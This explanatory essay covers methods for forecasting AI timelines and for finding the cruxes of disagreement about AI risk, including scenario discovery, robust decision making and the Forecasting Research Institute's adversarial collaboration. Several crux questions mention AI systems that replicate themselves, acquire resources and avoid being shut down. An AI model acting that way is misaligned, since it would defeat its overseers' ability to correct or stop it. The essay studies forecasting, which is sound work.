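Both versions rest on the same 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. Using the wrong fraction would do no harm if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates would be distorted, especially the second. In 2026, writing with Cunningham and colleagues, they called the findings inconclusive. Better data might not settle the question, because the two versions make different assumptions about whether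 researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

In the AI Futures Model, labour and computing power are mild complements, which is a middle position. By Whitfill and Wu's reasoning, automated coding could then never sustain an acceleration by itself, so the forecasters look to research taste. They are very uncertain how much automated coding could speed up research before reaching its ceiling. Their 90 percent interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2-fold to 201-fold.

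Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) raises a problem that also applies to taste. In its model, a researcher searches for ideas that work and must test each one. Intelligence improves the choice of idea but doesn't shorten the test. Suppose a clever researcher picks a good idea by skill 90 percent of the time, an ordinary researcher does so 10 percent of the time, and both otherwise pick at random. The clever researcher is then only 1.7 times as fast if half of all ideas are good, but 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred is good.

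Intelligence helps most where good ideas are rare, but progress there still takes at least as long as the necessary tests. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed 9 units of time when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff has to explain both why intelligence would help a lot and why the tests would be quick.

This objection applies only partly to AI research. Luuk accepts that tests in purely digital fields can run at computer speed, and much AI research is digital. But large training runs take weeks or months, so the objection has some force if experiments must be nearly as large as the latest model. A good researcher may also find a smaller experiment that answers the same question, a possibility Luuk excludes by assuming a fixed testing time.

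Assuming fixed computing power leaves out another feedback loop, in which better AI earns money, the money buys chips, and the chips make better AI. Epoch AI's GATE model is built around this loop. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) describes a possible result in which the economy grows explosively and people reinvest over a fifth of yearly output in AI. The report leaves calibrating the model with real-world data to further work, so this result shows what could happen under certain assumptions and is not a forecast.

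The software and economic loops can also cross the threshold together when neither could alone, because their strengths add up in the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive. For example, a software loop of 0.6 and economic loops of 0.5 would be enough. The economic loops take longer because they require building data centres.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a forecaster thinks that ratios of 0.7 and 1.2 are equally likely, and that the first doubling will take six months. Ten doublings would then take 19 months at the lower ratio or 13 years at the higher one. Using the average ratio, 0.95, gives four years, and averaging the two times gives a little over seven years. The forecaster expects neither of these averages, and an official who planned for either would be years late if the ratio were 0.7 and years early if it were 1.2.

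A median is no better here, because it has to fall on one side of the threshold. Someone who hears that doublings get 20 percent longer in the median run of the AI Futures Model will probably conclude that the model predicts no acceleration, even though 38 percent of its runs have acceleration. Medians near a threshold are also unstable. A tiny change to the inputs would move the median of 0.99 in Tadepalli's simulation above 1 and change the headline from "slows down" to "speeds up".

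*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. That date alone doesn't show that Erdil also sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 percent. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that either probability is high enough to need a serious plan.

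### How to report a threshold

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by giving the probability of each side of the threshold and the result on each side. In the example, using the AI Futures Model's 38 percent instead of even odds, the forecaster would report a 38 percent chance that ten doublings take about a year and a half and a 62 percent chance that they take about 13 years. A real report should give a range for each side, since ratios of 0.7 and 0.95 both count as acceleration but lead to quite different dates.

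The probability of crossing the threshold is not the same as the probability of a fast takeoff. With Lifland's settings, 43 percent of the December model's runs went from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years. In 38 percent of runs, there was the kind of acceleration that taste alone can produce, so at least 5 percent were fast without it. Growing computing power and further automation of coding can move a run quickly toward superintelligence even when each improvement is harder than the last. Lifland raised the 43 percent to 60, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

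The report should also state what the forecaster held fixed, because "a 38 percent chance of acceleration" has a different meaning if computing power and coding stay as they are than if both keep improving.

Finally, the probability of landing on each side of the threshold may depend on when the process starts. In the December model, 17 percent of all runs accelerated at least as strongly as *AI 2027*, compared with 35 percent of runs in which superhuman coding arrived in 2027. The forecasters built in part of this link by assuming that AI which improves quickly at coding also improves quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo was not sure the link was right. He thought a later start might lead to a faster takeoff because companies would have accumulated far more computing power by then.

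## Working back from an outcome to the assumptions behind it

Forecasters often want to know what would have to be true for a particular outcome to happen, such as an Automated Coder before 2028. To find out, they can run a model on many combinations of assumptions, mark the runs that end in that outcome, and look for what those runs have in common. Averages and shares of variance don't show this because they describe all the runs together.

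Researchers at RAND call this method of working backward scenario discovery. Groves and Lempert (2007) applied it to water management in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. They ran a simulation many times and used statistics to find the scenarios that mattered most for the decision, whereas planners usually choose their scenarios before the analysis.

### Coverage and density

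The eight runs of the simple uplift model are few enough to search by eye. Each run combines a low or high value of present uplift U (1.2 or 4), doubling time d (3.5 or 7 months) and required uplift A (10 or 32). An Automated Coder arrives before 2028 in three runs, all with U = 4.

In scenario discovery, a "box" is a set of limits on some of the parameters, with the others left free. Two measures show how well a box describes the marked runs:

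- coverage = marked runs inside the box / all marked runs
- density = marked runs inside the box / all runs inside the box

| Outcome | Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder before 2028 | U = 4 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| | U = 4 and d = 3.5 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| | U = 4 and A = 10 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Automated Coder after 2029 | U = 1.2 | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| | U = 1.2 and d = 7 | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| | U = 1.2, d = 7 and A = 32 | 1/1 | 1/1 |

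Full coverage means that no run outside the box has the outcome, so the box's conditions are necessary within these runs. Full density means that every run inside the box has the outcome, so the conditions are sufficient within these runs. Here, a high present uplift is necessary for an Automated Coder before 2028 but not sufficient. Also requiring a short doubling time makes the conditions sufficient, but the box then misses the run in which uplift doubles slowly and the required uplift is low.

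A date after 2029 requires all three slow values at once, so anyone who predicts one has to defend three claims, and a critic needs to overturn only one. For example, a doubling time of five and a half months is too short to produce a date after 2029, even with the other two values as slow as their ranges allow. Someone who predicts an early date mainly has to defend a high present uplift.

### Searching thousands of runs

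Larger models need an algorithm. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation on a model of this size and usually search the results with the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
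2. For each parameter, try cutting off the tenth of the runs with the lowest values, then the tenth with the highest.
3. Make whichever cut leaves the highest density.
4. Repeat with the smaller box until few runs are left.

The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor choice does little harm. It produces a sequence of boxes with rising density and falling coverage, and a person chooses among them.

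Suppose the uplift model again draws its parameters from their full ranges instead of only the ends. An Automated Coder then arrives before 2028 in 22 percent of runs. PRIM's first cut removes the tenth of runs with the lowest present uplift, below about 1.26. None of these runs has an Automated Coder before 2028, so density rises to 24 percent and coverage stays at 100. Later cuts reduce coverage. A box with U above 2 has 90 percent coverage and 49 percent density. Also limiting d to less than 5 months raises density to 78 percent but lowers coverage to 62.

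In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert used PRIM to study a proposal that the United States get a quarter of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They marked the runs in which this was especially expensive. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, repeats the search on their data, in which 89 of 882 runs are marked. The last box in the sequence contains only marked runs, but it holds just 45 of them (51 percent) and limits six parameters. An earlier box holds 75 percent of the marked runs, and 77 percent of the runs in it are marked. It limits only four parameters, so it is much easier to describe.

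Bryant and Lempert judged boxes by ease of interpretation as well as coverage and density. A box with two or three limits is easier to explain as a memorable story than a box with six. But in two experiments reported in Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, users preferred more accurate scenarios, so the simplest box may not be the one people want.

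### Testing a plan against many futures

Scenario discovery is one step in a larger procedure that RAND calls robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends robust decision making for futures that are too uncertain to plan for using predictions. Analysts test a plan under many combinations of assumptions, find the ranges of assumptions in which it fails, change the plan to do better there, and test it again. They look for a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. The procedure borrows from Assumption-Based Planning, but uses a computer to search for the assumptions that could make the plan fail.

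Lempert and Groves used this method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplied water to about 800,000 people in Southern California and expected perhaps 300,000 more by 2025. In 2010 they reported that the agency's plan could become very expensive under three conditions: a large fall in rain and snow, a bigger than expected effect of climate change on imported water, and less rain seeping into the ground. These conditions threatened the agency's two main sources, groundwater (56 percent of its supply) and imports (32 percent).

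Letting the agency adapt the plan as conditions changed removed 72 percent of the high-cost outcomes. A version that also expanded groundwater storage and recycling sooner removed more than 80 percent. These are percentages of simulated futures, so how well the new plan would perform in reality depends on how well the model represents the region's water.

Sarma and colleagues think that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a probability doesn't show how their own choices would affect the outcome. Robust decision making helps with this, as the uplift model can illustrate. Suppose a government wants a licensing system for advanced AI in place before an Automated Coder arrives, and setting one up takes 24 months. The plan fails in five of the eight runs, including all four with U = 4. An emergency version that takes 10 months fails in only one run, but it is expensive and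 disruptive.

The government could compromise by using the emergency version only if present uplift is near 4. This plan fails in two of the eight runs and avoids the rush in four. It works only if somebody can measure present uplift, so that is the measurement the government most needs.

### Keeping the runs that match an observation

Monte Carlo filtering also divides runs into two groups, but usually by whether they match observations. Robert Spear and George Hornberger developed it around 1980 for a model of algae growth in an Australian inlet, because they had poor estimates of many parameters. They separated the runs that reproduced the observed behaviour from those that didn't, then compared the values of each parameter in the two groups. If the values differ a lot, the parameter helps determine whether the model fits the observations. Lifland and colleagues used this method for their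 November forecast.

Suppose a reliable survey in February 2027 finds a coding uplift between 3 and 5. If the uplift model draws values from the same ranges as before, about a quarter of its runs would match. In the matching runs, uplift in August 2026 lies between 1.6 and 3.2, instead of between 1.2 and 4. The values of A, the required uplift, do not shift, because A has no effect on uplift in February 2027.

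The values of the doubling time, d, do not shift either. Every doubling time remains possible, but each one now goes with a particular range of starting uplift. Runs with a doubling time of 3.5 months match only if they start with an uplift between 1.6 and 2.2, while those with a doubling time of seven months have to start between 2.1 and 3.2. Comparing one parameter at a time misses this and could be misleading, so analysts should also plot the parameters in pairs. A second survey six months later would narrow the range of doubling times, because uplift would have grown much more in the runs where it doubles quickly.

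### What can go wrong with a box

The ranges determine which boxes exist. If the low end for present uplift rises from 1.2 to 1.7, as the updated METR figure suggested, the slowest of the eight runs takes 38 months and ends in October 2029. No run then reaches an Automated Coder after 2029, so there is nothing to search for. This result comes from the choice of ranges and doesn't show that an Automated Coder after 2029 is impossible.

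Density is also easy to mistake for a probability. A density of 78 percent means that 78 percent of the sampled runs in the box are marked, and the sampling may not reflect anyone's beliefs. An Automated Coder arrives after 2029 in one of the eight runs (12.5 percent), but in only about 2 percent of runs when the model draws values from each full range. Lifland, whose median is January 2030, gives the same outcome about an even chance. To get a probability from a box, a forecaster has to judge how likely its conditions are and how often the outcome would follow from them.

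With many parameters and few marked runs, a search will find patterns that are due to chance. Suppose a model has 33 parameters, none of which affects the outcome, and five runs are marked. For any one parameter, the chance that all five runs fall in the same half of its range is 1 in 16, so about two parameters would look important by accident. The single late run in the uplift model is an extreme case, because a box around one run can always reach full coverage and density. That model's formula shows that all three slow values do matter, but a more complicated model may have no formula to check against.

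Bryant and Lempert guarded against chance patterns by repeating the search on random subsets of the runs and checking whether it kept choosing the same parameters. *REDS* (2019), a paper on a faster version of the method, measures coverage and density on runs that the algorithm has not used, which is a simple precaution when the model runs quickly.

A box also separates early runs from late ones only roughly. In the uplift model, a slightly longer doubling time can offset a slightly higher present uplift, so the boundary between early and late dates is a curve. A box with straight sides either cuts off some early runs or lets in some late ones. Analysts can combine correlated parameters before they draw the box, but then its limits apply to mixtures of uplift and doubling time that are hard to explain.

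Correlated parameters also cause trouble earlier, when the analyst chooses the runs. Most searches draw each parameter independently, which can fill a box with combinations that nobody expects to occur. *A dependent sampling approach to Scenario Discovery* (van Droffelaar, 2020) presents a way to draw correlated parameters jointly. Doing so in the uplift model, where present uplift and the doubling time are correlated, would make dates after 2029 more common.

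Finally, the method takes work. *Sustainable Water and Environmental Management in the California Bay-Delta* (National Research Council, 2012) lists the main obstacles to robust decision making: analysts have to adapt their models to run many more times than usual, learn unfamiliar statistics, and make sure decision-makers understand the results.

### Use on AI futures

No published forecast of AI timelines appears to use scenario discovery. The nearest study is RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma 2025), which used robust decision making to compare 81 packages of government incentives for automation across thousands of simulated futures. Its economic model separates automation that replaces workers from automation that improves work machines already do. The simulated futures vary in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how much tasks depend on one another.

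All of the best packages included strong incentives for improving existing automation, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality. How much to encourage new automation depended mainly on assumptions about how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. A government adviser could therefore concentrate on these two assumptions. The finding covers only the uncertainties in Sytsma's model, and another model of the economy might give a different pair.

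*Occupational Tasks, Automation* (2025) also simulates an economic model many times and uses machine learning to measure how its parameters affect output, wages and workers' share of income. It concludes that policy can influence wages and workers' share largely independently of each other. But it estimates each parameter's general effect, as a sensitivity analysis does, rather than searching for the conditions that produce a particular outcome.

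*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 blog post, proposes building this kind of tool for organisations that work on AI policy. They could simulate tens of thousands of futures and use PRIM to find where their plans fail. The post's writer knew of nobody doing this in AI governance, which is probably right apart from Sytsma's study. The post also warns that governments and companies may keep the relevant facts secret, so a warning sign could become visible only when it is already time to act. Water planners mostly don't face this difficulty.

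Much of the work is already done for timelines, because the AI Futures Project simulates many runs to produce its ranges of dates. It could mark the runs that end before 2028, or after 2040, and search them with free software. METR found that the parameter for how quickly time horizon doublings get easier could by itself move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A box for the 2040s would probably limit that parameter first, and the search would show whether that limit is enough by itself or usually has to be combined with something else, such as slow growth in computing power.

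## Finding the questions on which forecasters disagree

Sensitivity analysis and scenario discovery need a model that both sides of a disagreement accept. Most people who disagree about AI don't share a model. The three forecasters at the AI Futures Project do, but they still adjusted its results by judgement. Another way to find the assumption behind a disagreement is to ask the people involved what would change their minds. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change a person's view on a larger question.

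### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux. Two people who disagree look for one claim that would change both their minds:

1. They state the disagreement precisely, for example as "An Automated Coder will exist before 2029".
2. Each person lists the beliefs behind their own answer and asks of each belief, "If this were false, would I change my answer?"
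3. They compare lists and look for a claim that one of them accepts and the other rejects, and that is a crux for both.
4. They look for evidence about that claim. If it is too broad to check, they treat it as a new disagreement and start again.

Suppose Ana and Ben both use the simple uplift model from August 2026, with a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Ana believes present uplift is 4, which gives September 2027. Ben believes it is 1.2, which gives May 2029. Present uplift is a double crux for them, because each would accept the other's date if they learned that the other was right about present uplift.

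Suppose Ana also thinks that uplift doubles every 3.5 months. If she learned that present uplift was 1.2, she would still expect an Automated Coder in July 2028, so present uplift is a crux for Ben but not for her. The doubling time isn't a crux for her either, because a present uplift of 4 gives an early date even if uplift doubles every five months. She would give up her early date only if she learned that she was wrong about both. People who have several sufficient reasons for a belief have no single crux, and experts often have several such reasons.

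The evidence for double crux is mostly testimony from people who use it, and there seems to be no published controlled trial. The closest thing to a test is a study in which people on opposite sides of the AI risk debate spent two months looking for cruxes.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, was 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly engaged with the arguments.

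*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up from April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

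The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. One sceptic doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher.

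Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result. In a closing survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments was much like the other side's own list. But listing arguments is a fairly weak test of understanding, and the study had no control group to show what the calls added. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the work as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration, in which opponents do research together.

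### Value of information

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used the participants' other answers to calculate the chance of a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

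They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. A question scores high only if the event is reasonably likely and its answer would make a real difference. The measure uses entropy, which expresses how uncertain someone is about a yes-or-no outcome with probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50 percent and falls to zero when p is 0 or 100 percent. If U is the catastrophe and C the crux, then

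value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

The formula in the institute's technical appendices instead adds up the expected gains in a forecaster's logarithmic score, but it gives the same result. Dividing that result by H(P(U)) gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove. The share would be 100 percent if the answer revealed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

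Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples that show how informative a typical participant found the best question for them:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Entropy now | 0.811 bits | 0.081 bits |
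| Expected entropy once they know | 0.769 bits | 0.073 bits |
| Share of uncertainty removed | about 5% | about 9% |
| The same share, using squared error | 4.7% | 1.4% |

The last row replaces entropy with the variance p(1 − p), the measure of uncertainty that corresponds to a squared-error score such as the Brier score. This gives the crux's first-order Sobol index. The two rules give nearly the same result for the concerned participant, but they rank the two people's cruxes in opposite orders. Under the logarithmic rule, the sceptic's crux is more informative because a move from 1 to 3.37 percent more than triples the risk. Under squared error, the concerned participant's crux is more informative because the sceptic's move is only about two percentage points.

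Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent was often more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent. That is reasonable for studying beliefs, but for making a decision, a question matters only if its answer could change what someone does. An official who would act only if the risk passed 5 percent would learn nothing useful from the sceptic's crux under either rule, because the sceptic's estimate stays below 5 percent whatever the answer.

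### Which questions mattered to whom

This table gives the median share of uncertainty that a question would remove in each group, by the logarithmic rule:

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
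| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5 percent or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters become 90 percent sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| The US economy grows by 4 percent a year | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That question doesn't help find the driving assumption, because it leaves open what would change those people's minds.

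A zero means that the typical member of the group expects the same risk whatever the answer. For example, the study's data, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, include a sceptic with the alias Eve. She thought there was a 15 percent chance that AI would be behind most of the costliest cyberattacks and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. She put the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent whether or not this happened.

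The zero for economic growth is more surprising, because people who argue about AI often argue about growth. Many participants thought 4 percent growth was not far out of line with the past, or saw no clear link to the risk. They also disagreed about what much faster growth would mean. When the researchers asked about a year of more than 15 percent growth in the world economy by 2070, ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

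With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking is noise. To see whether the order held, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the same participants, so the same person could be drawn more than once. The concerned group's top questions mostly stayed at the top, but most of the order among the sceptics' questions seemed due to chance.

### Value of discrimination

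A question can be informative for both sides without bringing them closer together. Value of discrimination measures how much less two people would disagree, on average, once they knew the answer. For two people whose forecasts are a and b, the study's measure of disagreement comes to

(a − b) × log (odds of a / odds of b)

An analyst calculates how much two people's present forecasts disagree, then how much their forecasts would disagree if the crux happened and if it didn't. The average of the last two figures, weighted by how likely the crux is, is the disagreement to expect once the crux is resolved. Since the two people usually disagree about that likelihood, the analyst uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. Subtracting the expected disagreement from the present one gives the value of discrimination, which is negative if resolving the crux is expected to increase their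 disagreement.

The METR question in the table above brought people together best. It was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, answered like this:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
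| If METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22 percent, and the measure of disagreement falls by 5.35 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as closing 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the two, apparently by taking 5.35 percent of the gap. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives a fall of 1.0 percentage point.

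Almost all of that fall comes from Yael, who thinks METR is more likely to find these abilities than the compromise probability implies. If Blake and Yael had given the question the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points would not have changed. Each person's present forecast is already the average of the forecasts they would make after each answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is, so neither can expect to move in a particular direction. Unless their forecasts would cross, a question can be expected to narrow the gap in points between two people only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. They also need to agree roughly on what the answer implies.

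This gives a practical test for choosing a crux and explains why some pairs did much better than the median. Riley, a concerned participant, thought there was a 55 percent chance that METR would find these abilities, while Flint, a sceptic, thought there was a 1 percent chance. Knowing the answer would remove about 23 percent of their disagreement.

The sceptics' low forecasts for the METR question also made it hard to see how much the question could matter to them. Their median estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, if METR found the abilities, but they gave that only a 1 percent chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' median value of information using the concerned group's probabilities for the event, it became about 120 times as large. A forecaster who asks how much an event would change their mind should therefore also work out the question's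 value using their opponent's probability for the event.

The question about alignment researchers had the opposite effect. Riley's forecast of 30 percent would fall to 15 if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8 if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, wouldn't change her forecast in either case. Since both expected the researchers not to change their minds, learning the answer would leave the pair about 10 percent further apart on average.

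### Why no question explained much

Arithmetic is part of the reason a crux may remove only 5 percent of a disagreement. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 1 percent. One sceptic worked this out during the study. They thought there was an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that it was too low and multiplied it by ten.

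The 2030 deadline also limits what anyone can learn. The years from 2023 to 2030 are 9 percent of the time to 2100, so if evidence arrived at a steady rate, 5 percent of it would be a lot for one question to supply. The short period is a weaker explanation for the concerned group. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics, so they should expect the evidence to arrive early.

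There may also be no single crux, as with Ana. The study measured questions one at a time, and several together might explain far more. Adding up the percentages would not show how much more, because the questions overlap. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the institute's own summary, points out that AI is more likely to write and deploy AI in a world where METR finds power-seeking AI. Analyzing a model one assumption at a time has the same weakness.

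The questions may also have been too vague. A participant who expects dangerous AI and hears "An AI resisted being shut down" will probably imagine something alarming, while a sceptic will imagine a technicality that meets the wording. Their conditional forecasts are then about different events. In a comment on the summary, Ryan Greenblatt also objected to the larger question. His forecast for extremely bad outcomes was close to the concerned group's, but he thought extinction itself was perhaps five times less likely. The concerned group and the sceptics could therefore have been arguing partly about a definition.

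The researchers' survey on longer periods supports that suspicion. It asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or leave people with very low well-being:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts nearly agree. Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Much of their disagreement about 2100 is therefore about how long it would take to get from such AI to a catastrophe, which none of the questions about 2030 could measure directly. Thousand-year forecasts are not very reliable as predictions, but they show which part of the scenario the groups dispute.

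The remaining explanation is that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that many species have died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. This fits the rankings, since the sceptics' forecasts responded to events such as an AI influencing an election and hardly at all to a theoretical solution of the alignment problem. But "worldview" is partly a name for whatever the questions failed to capture, and the study could not measure it separately. If worldviews are the main cause of the disagreement, two people would do better to discuss which past events are a fair comparison for AI than to forecast another benchmark.

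### Getting better questions from interviews

If the questions were the problem, a better way of writing them should help. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the same institute's attempt to find one between May 2022 and October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

The interviewer first asked each interviewee how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked which events had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best candidate, made it more specific and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated this for two later dates, each time assuming the earlier events had occurred. The result is a conditional tree, a chain of events with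 a probability attached to each step. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their ideas led to one of the most valuable questions.

The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one. The team used these ratings, along with rankings by colleagues who stood in for concerned experts, to choose a short list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on the list. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

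Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). One of the best was whether AI systems would take away basic freedoms on a large scale, for example by stopping 5 percent of a country's adults from voting. It reduced the average rater's uncertainty by 3.55 percent. The question of whether a computer would convince judges that it is human, which is popular on Metaculus, reduced it by 0.27 percent.

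The comparison favours the interview questions in two ways. People on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and nobody wrote the popular ones to be informative about extinction. More importantly, the interview questions had already been filtered, partly using the judgements of the same eight people who later scored them. As a check, the team also kept two interview questions picked at random from the lower half of the ranking. These came 13th and 20th of the 23 questions in the final comparison, among the popular ones. Two questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that much of the interview questions' advantage came from selecting among many candidates, and that an ordinary interview question may be no better than a popular one.

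The raters were also unrepresentative. All eight put the risk below 1 percent, and all had taken part in the adversarial collaboration. The "nine times as informative" figure therefore reflects only how informative the questions were to eight sceptics. Experts rated fewer questions and tended to prefer ones about advanced abilities and successful alignment, while the superforecasters preferred ones about concrete harm.

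McCaslin and colleagues addressed one gap in the earlier study by asking the superforecasters for the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers to their four best questions, and for the risk of extinction under each combination. This shows whether two questions give the same information or each adds something the other doesn't. This method is laborious, and ten questions would have 1,024 combinations. A forecaster with less time could interview a few people who disagree, write one or two questions from each conversation, and ask everybody for combined forecasts on only the best three.

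### Comparing arguments without probabilities

Forecasters can find the question they disagree on without using numbers. In 2025, writers who worked on *AI 2027* published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon. Without either side changing its position, the statement narrowed a broad dispute to whether strong AGI is near, which evidence can help answer.

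Language models can do some of this sorting on existing text. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used several of them to break down arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitions, facts, claims about causes, and moral values. Disagreements about existential risk were mainly over claims about causes, especially whether people can design complex systems to behave as intended or whether unplanned behaviour emerges. Moral values played little part. The method can cover far more material than interviewers can, but it records the reasons people give in public. These are not necessarily cruxes, and the only way to tell is to ask people whether they would change their minds without those reasons.

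### A crux that has already resolved

One of the 2023 questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium problem, was proved with AI in November 2026. The sceptics, who were less worried about AI, had thought such a result more likely than the concerned participants had, with a median forecast of 20 percent against 10 percent.

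Both groups' answers imply that this should hardly change their forecasts. The concerned group's median risk was 20 percent if it happened and about 24 percent if it didn't, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't. But participants gave these answers in ten minutes, about an event at any time before 2030, and an early solution may be more informative than a late one. The institute could now ask the same 22 people for their forecasts again. If the new forecasts differ greatly from the ones they said they would hold, value-of-information scores based on such quick answers are much less trustworthy.

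## Checking assumptions against events

The answer to a crux is most useful when forecasters have said beforehand how it would change their forecast. In Assumption-Based Planning, an observation chosen in advance for this purpose is called a signpost. To set a signpost for an assumption, a forecaster decides what to observe, which value would break the assumption, and how the forecast would then change.

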